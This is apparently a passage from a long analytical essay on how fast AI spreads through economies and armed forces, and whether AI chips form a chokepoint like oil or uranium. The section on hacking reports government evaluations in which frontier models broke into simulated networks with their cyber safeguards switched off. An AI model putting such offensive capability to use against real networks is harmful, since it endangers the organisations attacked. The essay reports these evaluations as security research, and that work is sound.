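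They also argued that governments can't keep rivals from building advanced AI, because the core techniques are well known and other states can match the frontier within months. Measured lags support the claim that others catch up within months. It is less certain that the core techniques will stay well known, because leading laboratories are starting to withhold more in an industry that has published much of its work. If they are right, though, every major power will have nearly the same models, and the contest will depend on who uses them best. Ding reaches the same conclusion from history, and he expects no country to monopolize innovation in a field as broad as AI.

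In the same post, Kapoor and Narayanan write that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to slowly adopt AI. Their evidence about offices and factories is therefore no reason for a government to worry less about cyberattacks, and they don't present it as one. They recommend stronger defenses across society against such risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI research has held up less well. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. After METR's findings at Anthropic, "nowhere close" no longer fits, even though people still choose most of the research directions. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that their economic argument still holds, since a hospital's rules and a customer's habits don't change just because an AI improves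 its own design. Ding made much the same argument in 2024.

### Counting users

People often cite ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users about two months after its launch as proof that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that many of those users were just curious, and that growth slowed once they had tried it, reaching about 200 million users a year later. That objection no longer holds, since OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, from September 2026, put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. They also objected that a user count does not show what people do with the product or for how long, and this applies equally to the newer figure.

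A simple formula shows how much this matters. As a first approximation,

*rise in productivity = share of work hours that involve AI × extra output in those hours*.

In his talk, Narayanan cites survey results from 2024 showing that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The original essay, as quoted by *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, estimates that this raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply 25 percent more output in the hours with AI. Applying the 25 percent to the share of adults who used AI, instead of the share of work hours, would give a rise of 10 percent, which is 11 to 80 times too high.

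Surveys of firms find much lower AI use than surveys of workers, but both can be right. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found that around 7 percent of US firms used AI, mostly larger ones and those in knowledge-intensive industries. Anthropic (2025) reported that 40 percent of US employees used AI at work, up from 20 percent in 2023, and that the internet had taken about five years to spread as far as AI did in two. A count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank with 100,000 employees, and employees can use a chatbot at work before their employer has adopted anything. Anthropic sells AI to businesses and has an interest in showing rapid adoption, but it also reports that use is concentrated in a few regions and a few kinds of task.

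| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion weekly OpenAI users (2026) | People who use a product | Hours, purpose, whether it is for work |
| 40 percent of US employees (2025) | Workers who report any use at work | Hours and results |
| 7 percent of US firms (2025) | Firms that use AI | The size of the firm and how much it uses AI |
| 0.5 to 3.5 percent of US work hours (2024) | Time | Extra output in that time |

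The figures for firms and work hours are surely higher by now, because use was growing and the models have improved enormously. They still show why a claim about economic effect should give work hours and output. Counts of users, adopters or "organizations experimenting with AI" are compatible with an effect of almost any size.

Even a survey within one profession can mislead. The American Medical Association reported that a majority of doctors used AI, but this included software that types up dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11 percent the year before. Users' own estimates of how much time they save can also mislead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that METR found a difference between the productivity gains people perceived and those it measured.

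National statistics have the opposite weakness, since they can miss a real effect. If AI had raised US productivity by 0.875 percent over two years, it would have added less than half a percentage point a year to growth, which is within normal variation. Average growth up to the spring of 2026 rules out an economic explosion so far, but is compatible with a modest effect that is rising quickly. It is also weak evidence of how large the effect will eventually be, since electricity was in use for decades before it showed clearly in productivity figures.

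### Agents that do their own installing

People who expect rapid diffusion mostly accept this history but deny that it applies to highly capable AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the argument to Aschenbrenner. The argument is that chatbots are tools, so people must learn to use them and rearrange their work to benefit. A sufficiently capable agent would be more like a new employee, and firms routinely hire employees without reorganizing first. The agent would read the company's files, learn on the job, work with the old software and fix whatever was blocking its own deployment.

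If that happens, Ding's bottleneck could also disappear. His theory depends on the supply of ordinary engineers, and agents could do those engineers' work. Wei and Solingen ask in their review whether AI might differ from earlier technologies by replacing workers and so driving its own spread. Ding has acknowledged that with agents, adoption may become largely a matter of communicating well, and that creativity or the humanities could matter more than he had assumed.

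Competition might then force slower firms to follow. If one insurer handles claims at a tenth of the cost, its rivals must do the same or lose customers. This argument supports rapid adoption better than it supports growth. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in law and scientific research, competition can turn productivity gains into an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file twice as many motions, every law firm adopts AI quickly, but the court resolves no more cases than before.

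The evidence on agents so far comes largely from software and AI companies. These are close to the easiest case, since the work is digital, the staff built the tools and no regulator has to approve each change. Even there, OpenAI's agents often needed help, and Google DeepMind measured no significant speed-up. Outside the labs, OpenAI has sent its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models, which would be unnecessary if its agents could install themselves.

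The fast-growing revenue of AI companies is better evidence for the other side. Customers who pay much more for AI are probably using it more deeply, or expect to. But their spending reflects the gains they hope for, and some of it goes to trials that will fail.

Claims based on AI demonstrations need careful checking. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined the announcement and found that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Google had not said how many attempts came before the successful one, or whether the agents had copied public code. Plenty of such code exists, because students often write toy operating systems. The $916.92 covers the agents' computing but not the work of the people who prepared the task, so comparing it with the salaries of a programming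 team would repeat the mistake people made with DeepSeek's $5.6 million. The reviewers still concluded that the experiment added to the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

Agents can now clearly do long stretches of some jobs. The claim that they also remove the need for firms to reorganize is still mostly a forecast. If it is right, firms in ordinary industries such as insurance or logistics would start to report large savings without months of preparation.

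### Two countries compared

An invented example shows how a lead in models trades off against faster adoption. Country A has the best AI. At the start, its workers use AI in 5 percent of their hours, and this share rises by 2 points a year. AI initially raises their output in those hours by 30 percent, and this gain rises by 10 points a year as models improve. Country B is six months behind in models, so its gain per hour is always 5 points lower. Its workers start by using AI in only 3 percent of their hours, but this share rises by 3 points a year.

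| Year | A: share of hours × extra output | A: rise in productivity | B: share of hours × extra output | B: rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% × 30% | 1.5% | 3% × 25% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 7% × 40% | 2.8% | 6% × 35% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 11% × 60% | 6.6% | 12% × 55% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 15% × 80% | 12.0% | 18% × 75% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 25% × 130% | 32.5% | 33% × 125% | 41.3% |

B draws level with A after three years, although its models never catch up. If A's lead in models were doubled from six months to a year, B would need just over four years to draw level.

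With capable agents, A stays ahead only if it can keep them to itself, or if they make adoption equally fast everywhere, so that B loses its advantage. If agents instead double the speed of adoption in A at once and in B six months later, when B gets equally good ones, B draws level even sooner, after two and a half years, because doubling helps the faster adopter more. Agents that make a country's own skills and institutions irrelevant to diffusion are therefore a bigger problem for skeptics who rely on Ding than agents that speed up diffusion in general.

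Faster adoption also takes a long time to change the ranking of states. Ding puts China's total output at about 65 percent of America's. If B started at 65 percent of A's output and nothing else changed, it would reach about 66 percent after five years and 70 percent after ten, even though AI would raise its output by a larger percentage than A's.

The formula behind these figures assumes that people do the work and AI helps them. If agents did whole jobs on their own, a country's output would depend on how many agents it could run rather than on how many of its workers' hours involved AI. A state with far more chips could then outgrow one that was better at training engineers.

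## How quickly armed forces turn AI into military advantage

A war can end in weeks, whereas outgrowing a rival takes decades, so a lead of a few months in AI might matter a great deal if armed forces could use a better model at once. How much it matters depends on the conversion time, which is the time needed to turn a technical capability into usable power. Conversion takes days for some military uses of AI and many years for others.

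### Money, organization and the aircraft carrier

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain which states gain from a military innovation, and applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). In his theory, an innovation spreads slowly if it costs a lot or if armed forces have to reorganize to use it. The cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether civilians also buy the technology. Reorganizing is hardest when the innovation changes what a force sees as its main task, or threatens the status of its leading members, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Expensive innovations that fit the existing organization favor rich states that already lead, but innovations that require major reorganization can favor a newcomer, because the leader has the most invested in the old way of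 fighting.

The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but valued it mainly for planes that could spot targets for battleships. Japan and the United States had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields, which transformed naval warfare. Other navies could see how this worked but still found it very hard to copy. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and when Horowitz wrote, China had been working on it for two decades and was only starting to do it well.

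The history of the aircraft carrier doesn't fully support either side of the AI debate. Britain gained little from being the first to build carriers, as a skeptic would expect. But the United States has kept its advantage in carriers ever since, largely because reorganizing a navy around them was so difficult. A technology that is slow to produce military advantage can therefore still give one state a lasting lead, though that state may be the first to learn to use the technology rather than the one that invented it.

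Horowitz argued that AI resembles the internal combustion engine or electricity more than a weapon, because it can go into almost anything. Commercial demand spreads such technology quickly. Nineteenth-century armies used railroads to mass their troops, but no army could keep that advantage to itself because freight paid for dense networks in many countries. If AI spreads the same way, being first would bring little advantage. Armies would end up with systems of similar quality and compete on quantity again. Rich countries with small populations, such as Australia, could also use machines to make up for a shortage of soldiers.

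He also considered the case where the most important military uses have no civilian counterpart. No company needs software that coordinates a battle at machine speed while the enemy tries to jam and deceive it. Such software might depend on classified information and on more computing power than most countries can afford. Rivals would then have to steal it or develop it themselves, so the first state to have it would keep its advantage longer. Competition would remain among the United States, China and Russia, and a great power that failed to adapt would lose more.

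Since 2018, the models themselves have come to fit the commercial case. The same model can draft insurance letters and summarize intelligence reports, and anyone can download one that is a few months behind the best. But the classified data, the links to sensors and weapons, and the practice of commanders still fit the alternative case. Horowitz wrote about narrow systems built for one task and left AGI outside the scope of his article. He doubted that any country would get far enough ahead in AGI to lock in its lead, but didn't argue the point at length.

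His theory also predicts which uses will come first. Project Maven, a US program to analyze drone video automatically, was easy to accept because it threatened nobody's career. The X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, was a possible rival to crewed combat aircraft, and the US Navy chose instead to buy a refueling drone that supports those aircraft.

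### Weisiger's case against easy victories

Horowitz had set aside the harder question of how much getting AGI first would help a state in war. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, takes it up in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) and concludes that the advantages would be real but easy to overstate.

He begins with the enemy's ability to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south. The attack succeeds 90 percent of the time where the defense is thin and 20 percent of the time where it is strong. If the defender tosses a coin to decide which sector to strengthen, the chance of success is

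0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

wherever the attacker strikes, and no amount of intelligence can improve it. Weisiger's historical example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940. It relied on a deception that worked, but if the French and British generals had seen through it sooner, they could have cut off the advancing army. An AGI might have found the same gamble, but it would still have been a gamble.

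Randomizing protects the defender against a cleverer enemy, but if the attacker's sensors or hackers discover which sector is strong, the attacker's chance of success rises from 55 to 90 percent. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) raises another difficulty, which is that some moves look good for several steps and turn out badly only later. A side that can plan ten steps ahead can therefore set traps that a side planning six steps ahead will not see. A small difference in planning ability could then have a sudden, large effect. War has more hidden information and luck than chess, which makes long traps less reliable, but Weisiger's argument doesn't rule them out.

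Weisiger next argues that an AGI could find the way to attack prepared defenses with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. Modern firepower destroys troops that mass in one place, so defenders disperse, hide and give up territory to gain time. Well-supplied defenders with advanced AI of their own would be even harder to dislodge.

Acting faster than the enemy runs into a limit of supply. A system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so the owner has to keep replacing it. If an army receives *r* new drones a day and loses a fraction *d* of its drones each day, the size of its drone force settles at

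*N* = *r* / *d*.

An army that starts with 10,000 drones, receives 200 a day and loses 5 percent a day will have about 7,000 left after two weeks and will eventually level off at 4,000. Better software that cut daily losses to 4 percent would raise the final number to 5,000, while doubling factory output would raise it to 8,000. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would also run the factories, and he imagines billions of drones. That would remove Weisiger's limit, but only once the factories existed.

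Weisiger thinks nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on a great power's core interests, because they are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner points to Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which the defenders stopped about 99 percent of some 300 missiles and drones. That rate would be too low against nuclear warheads. If each of 300 warheads had an independent 99 percent chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. To be 99 percent sure of stopping them all, the defense could miss only about one warhead in 30,000.

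But Aschenbrenner's scenario doesn't rely on interceptors alone. If sabotage and a first strike destroyed 95 percent of the 300 warheads, the same defense would have an 86 percent chance of stopping all 15 that remained. A leader would still have to accept a 14 percent risk of losing at least one city and trust systems that nobody had used together. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine a rational government trying this, but governments have taken terrible risks when they thought waiting was worse.

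Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find. Pruet and colleagues consider what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol. They present this as an illustration and report no confirmed breakthrough in the superconducting materials that could make such advanced sensors practical. A navy would also have to place the sensors across whole oceans, which its rivals would probably notice.

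Finally, Weisiger argues that victory on the battlefield doesn't secure political aims. The United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq and still couldn't establish the governments it wanted. This is a strong argument against the idea that a leader in AI could rule other countries. It is a weaker one against the dominance doctrine, in which the leader only has to stop rival AI programs, because destroying data centers is a much smaller task than governing a country.

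### Ukraine and the Pentagon

The war in Ukraine supports Weisiger's view of countermeasures. As drones became more important, both sides put more effort into jamming them and hung nets to catch them. Both also began to fly drones controlled through a thin trailing optical fiber, which radio jamming can't disrupt. Pruet and colleagues note that the war has undermined old assumptions about whether large weapons can survive. Drones have therefore changed the fighting a great deal without giving either side a quick victory. But Russia and Ukraine are close in drone technology, so the war is good evidence about leads of months but not about leads of 20 years.

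The Pentagon's records show that armed forces can take a long time to get a model that civilians already have. In January 2026 it adopted an AI strategy that aims to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy was the Pentagon's third for AI in about four years.

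A month before setting that target, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal for commercial AI models that initially offered Google's Gemini, and promised to add ChatGPT and Grok soon. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). Both models went live on August 31, almost nine months after the promise (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). They were approved for sensitive data but not for classified data.

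At least one change on classified networks went faster. The Pentagon had relied on Anthropic's models there until the two disagreed over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Around the end of February, it ordered its staff to remove them. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other companies' models by September 10, and that the work on Maven, now a system for intelligence and targeting, had moved "months ago". Its source was Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, who had good reason to describe the move as a success. If he was right, replacing the model inside Maven took less than five months, much less than the year or more that Graylin gives for accrediting a model. The replacement was probably faster because the connections, users and procedures already existed.

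Armed forces can have access to a model without making full use of it. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), out of more than 3 million people who were meant to get it. But an official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where they couldn't build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, but it fits what Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues, that AI's military impact is "not predominantly dependent on the technology, but on the assimilation process".

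Delays in military adoption matter more than a country's lead in AI when that lead is short. If US planners used a 20-month-old model against Iran, as Graylin reports, they gained nothing from a three-month lead over Chinese laboratories. Chinese planners might use equally old models, but comparable figures for China's armed forces are scarce.

American delays may not stay this long. In October the US Army opened Project Gatekeeper, a system for approving software faster. Mitchell (2026) reported in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that frontier models would soon help with the system's security tests. A government at war could also waive many of the checks that take so long in peacetime.

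### What the Gulf War shows

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the 1991 Gulf War is a serious challenge to Weisiger's point about prepared defenses. Attackers normally need three to five times as many troops as a dug-in defender. The US-led coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers but won easily, thanks to guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights with a longer range at night and through dust. A large enough technological lead can clearly overcome a prepared defense. Weisiger would reply that Iraq's army was unprepared for modern battle, and that an advanced military without AGI would do much better than Iraq did.

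In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition's lead was in weapons its troops already had and knew how to use. The F-117 stealth aircraft, for example, had first flown ten years earlier, in 1981. A state that gets superintelligence first would instead start with a lead in research. Its rivals would have time to spy, disperse their forces and threaten retaliation while it turned that lead into working weapons.

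Fighting also takes preparation. The ground war in the 1991 Gulf War lasted 100 hours, but the coalition first spent more than five months moving its forces into place and over five weeks bombing. A three-month lead would have ended before the preparations did. For "mere months" to be decisive, as Aschenbrenner claims they could be, forces would have to be in position already, or the weapon would have to require very little preparation. He suggests hacking, swarms of small drones that threaten enemy leaders, and new biological weapons.

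Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* lists wars in which leaders wrongly expected a quick victory, including Germany in 1914, the United States in Vietnam and Russia in Ukraine in 2022. The list isn't a random sample, and the article acknowledges that rapid victories happen. More usefully, it argues that governments start wars because they believe they will win easily, so an imagined advantage from AI could be as dangerous as a real one.

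### Hacking can convert in days

Weisiger names cyber operations as the area in which an AGI could most plausibly far outperform people, and the newest evidence supports this. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AI Security Institute (AISI) simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both OpenAI models solved the network in every completed run without human help.

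From November 10 to 13, AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released. It succeeded in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that several conditions limit the result. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A government could probably get a version without safeguards, so for a government the lack of defenders matters most. An intruder that is easy to detect can still succeed when nobody is monitoring the network, but a real military network has staff who can cut it off.

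Breaking into a computer system is also only part of a military operation. The attacker has to reach the systems that matter and, at a useful moment, do damage that the victim can't quickly repair. Weisiger points out that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but never disabled the country. He also argues that no AGI could reliably get into systems with no connection to outside networks. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, did get into such a system at an Iranian enrichment plant and wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. But the attack took a long time to prepare, and Iran kept enriching uranium.

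Criminals are using AI this way too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, although the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many relied on cheap open models or on illegally resold access. Fast conversion therefore also helps followers, which makes it harder for the leading state to monopolize the benefits. Followers can use the same skills to steal the leader's models. A Chinese open-weight model also passed roughly Mythos Preview's level on a general index within seven months.

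The leader's best chance is therefore a short period in which its models find weaknesses that its rivals' models can't find and fix. How long this lasts depends on the defenders. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. But organizations still have to install the patches. Martin (2026) also reported, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that a senior NCSC official argued defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A surprise attack could therefore plausibly disrupt a rival's AI program for weeks, but keeping the program down for years would take repeated success against defenders who knew they were under attack.

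### Telling days from years

Turning AI into military advantage takes days if a unit already has the equipment, training and authority and needs only better software. Each additional requirement adds time. The estimates below are rough and start from the moment a capable model exists.

| Military use | Likely conversion time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into poorly defended networks | Hours to days | Finding a way in |
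| Disabling a chosen military system by hacking | Weeks to years | Reaching isolated systems, planning the damage |
| A new model in an existing intelligence system | Months | Security approval, integration |
| Better software for drones already in service | Weeks to months | Testing, enemy countermeasures |
| Large autonomous forces that replace crewed aircraft or ships | Years | Factories, training, resistance from existing branches |
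| Finding submarines or stopping a nuclear attack | Many years | New science, then building sensors and interceptors in huge numbers |

A new claim's place in the table depends on four questions: whether anybody has to build hardware in large numbers, whether the new system takes over the main job of a powerful military branch, whether it needs access to classified networks, and whether the enemy can see it coming and adapt. If the answer to all four is no, a lead of a few months can matter. If the system needs new factories or a new kind of force, a three-month lead in AI models will probably matter much less than which side builds and reorganizes faster.

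People who skip these questions tend to apply one timescale to everything. They treat a 15-hour test result as the length of a war, or assume that a nine-month approval delay also slows hackers, who can work on unclassified machines.

The uses of AI that are slow to produce a military advantage are also much easier to see. Rivals can count factories and watch exercises, just as they can watch a shipyard build a carrier. Horowitz warned that rivals can't measure each other's progress in AI this way and will be tempted to assume the worst. The problem is greatest in hacking, where a government may not learn that a rival has pulled ahead until its own networks fail.

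## Are AI chips a chokepoint like oil, rubber or uranium?

A chokepoint is a stage of supply that one state or a few allies control and others cannot quickly replace. A state that wants many drones, data centers or AI agents needs many chips, and the United States and its allies control most of the supply. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in the hope of holding back Chinese AI. In the twentieth century, states cut their rivals off from nitrates, oil, rubber, uranium and computers. Some of these cutoffs set the target back by years, while others had very little effect.

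### From design to finished chip

The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them. TSMC uses lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with patterns of light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

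China has its own companies at most of these stages. Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC prints them with older lithography machines, and CXMT makes memory. But no Chinese company supplies EUV machines.

Washington can forbid foreign companies from supplying China with products that rely on American technology, but in practice it needs allied governments to cooperate. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that US senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers, which suggests that the allies' current limits are less strict.

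### Five questions and five older cases

Five questions show how strong a chokepoint is:

1. How few suppliers are there, and do they act together?
2. How long does the target need to develop a substitute?
3. Can it build up stocks beforehand?
4. How much can it smuggle?
5. Can it retaliate?

In 1942, after Japan conquered the rubber plantations of Southeast Asia, the United States had to calculate whether stocks and rationing would last until synthetic rubber could fill the gap. A committee under the financier Bernard Baruch counted 631,000 tons of rubber in stock or due from abroad by January 1944. Essential needs over that period came to 842,000 tons, even with no new tires for private cars. Synthetic rubber had to cover the missing 211,000 tons, and American factories made about 230,000 tons in 1943, so stocks and rationing lasted just long enough.

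| Case | Suppliers | Substitute | Stocks | Smuggling | Retaliation | Time bought, and what it provoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nitrates, 1914 | Chile, with Britain controlling the sea | Under a year to the first large output | Several months, plus captured cargoes | Little | Submarine attacks on shipping | Months for explosives, though fertilizer stayed scarce; a synthetic industry that later ruined Chile's |
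| Oil for Japan, 1941 | The US sold about 80 percent; Britain and the Dutch joined in | Synthetic fuel, which never reached the planned scale | Up to two years | Little | War | Just over four months; Japan attacked and seized the Dutch East Indies' oil |
| American rubber, 1941 | Southeast Asia, about 90 percent | About two years | Over a year with rationing | Small legal imports from elsewhere | Already at war | No crippling shortage; a huge synthetic rubber industry |
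| Uranium, from 1944 | Britain and the US bought up the richest known ore | Poorer ore, within a few years | About 100 tons captured in Germany | Not needed | None | Perhaps a year or two; a vast Soviet mining effort |
| CoCom, 1949–94 | The US and its allies, 17 states by the end | Decades, and never complete | Aged quickly | Substantial, with much spying | Little | Years in computing; a policy of copying Western machines |

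Nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives and fertilizer, were a weak chokepoint because a substitute existed before the First World War. German chemists had worked for years on making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and BASF opened its first ammonia factory in 1913. After the blockade began, BASF still had to learn to turn ammonia into nitrate on a large scale, which took until 1915.

The Anglo-American uranium purchases failed for a different reason. The buyers concentrated on rich ore, especially from the Belgian Congo, and underestimated what the Soviet Union could do with poor ore from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. A uranium shortage did slow the Soviet program at first. Its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, thought the uranium captured in Germany had saved about a year.

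The oil embargo was the most severe of the five because Japan had no substitute for oil and its stocks were running down. The shrinking stocks also gave Japanese leaders a deadline, and they chose to fight while they still had fuel.

The closest precedent for chip controls is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to the communist bloc. Like chip controls, it restricted machines and knowledge that kept improving. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, which IBM had announced in 1964. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Companies also evaded the controls. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, with controllers from a Norwegian company. Central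 planning also held back Soviet computing, so CoCom was not the only cause of the lag.

### Controls that keep changing

The October 2022 rules covered all chips above certain technical limits. Washington widened them a year later, which ended legal sales of the H800 chips that DeepSeek had used (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026). Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By then Beijing had its own doubts and restricted H20 imports.

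In January 2026 the United States eased its restrictions on exporting a much more powerful chip, the H200, to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that officials had refused such exports by default but would now consider them case by case, provided that the seller showed US supply was sufficient and met other conditions. China required its companies to get approval before buying. Graylin cites remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that no H200s had been sold.

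Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips abroad. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that sales to companies with a Chinese parent need a license wherever the buyer is. On November 16 the bureau restricted remote access through data centers in other countries. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the new rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and gives companies with pending sales 90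 days to get them.

This record makes the controls hard to judge as a single policy. Chinese companies can buy more chips whenever enforcement pauses, and each new ban gives them another reason to invest in domestic ones. A steady policy would have had at least one of these drawbacks, but the shifting US policy has had both.

### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. On paper, Huawei's chips will have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's will have that of 23 million. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power, and only 6 percent at the extremes of the estimates. Huawei's best 2026 chip has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022.

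Even this output depends on foreign parts. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the remaining 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Chinese memory production is growing fast, but from a very low base. In 2028 Nvidia will probably have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and nine times as much computing power per gigabyte of it. Multiplying these gives a 99-fold gap in total computing power, so if Huawei relied only on Chinese memory, it would produce about 1 percent as much as Nvidia. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies supplied, it would reach 11 percent.

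SMIC's best process in mass production puts 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips. SMIC can print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower, costs more and causes more defects. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines for more advanced lithography before 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light but had not yet produced working chips. ASML needed well over a decade to get from its first EUV prototypes to mass production. Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing that it can be done, and some used to work for ASML.

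Software is another weakness of Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next-generation model.

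Graylin is probably right that the controls push China to make its own chips, since a Chinese company that can't count on Nvidia has a strong reason to help Huawei fix its software. But judging by the output figures, those chips will probably remain scarce for years. Beijing has also limited purchases of American chips that Washington was willing to sell, so it would probably have protected Huawei even under looser controls. The argument that sales would keep China dependent on American technology holds only if China would accept the dependence.

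### Counting the chips China already has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5 to 15 percent, partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates where chips have ended up since 2022, regardless of who owns them, and finds about 10 percent in China and 72 percent in the United States. Segal's figure of 15 percent, for May 2025, is China's share of GPU cluster performance.

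Smuggling explains much of the difference between the first two. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimates smuggling in two ways. Epoch AI first collected allegations of diverted chips from indictments and news reports, discounted them for errors and failed deliveries, and scaled up the result to account for undetected cases. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI then estimated how many dealers in China sold banned chips and how many chips each sold, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

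The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade records are a separate clue, since China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

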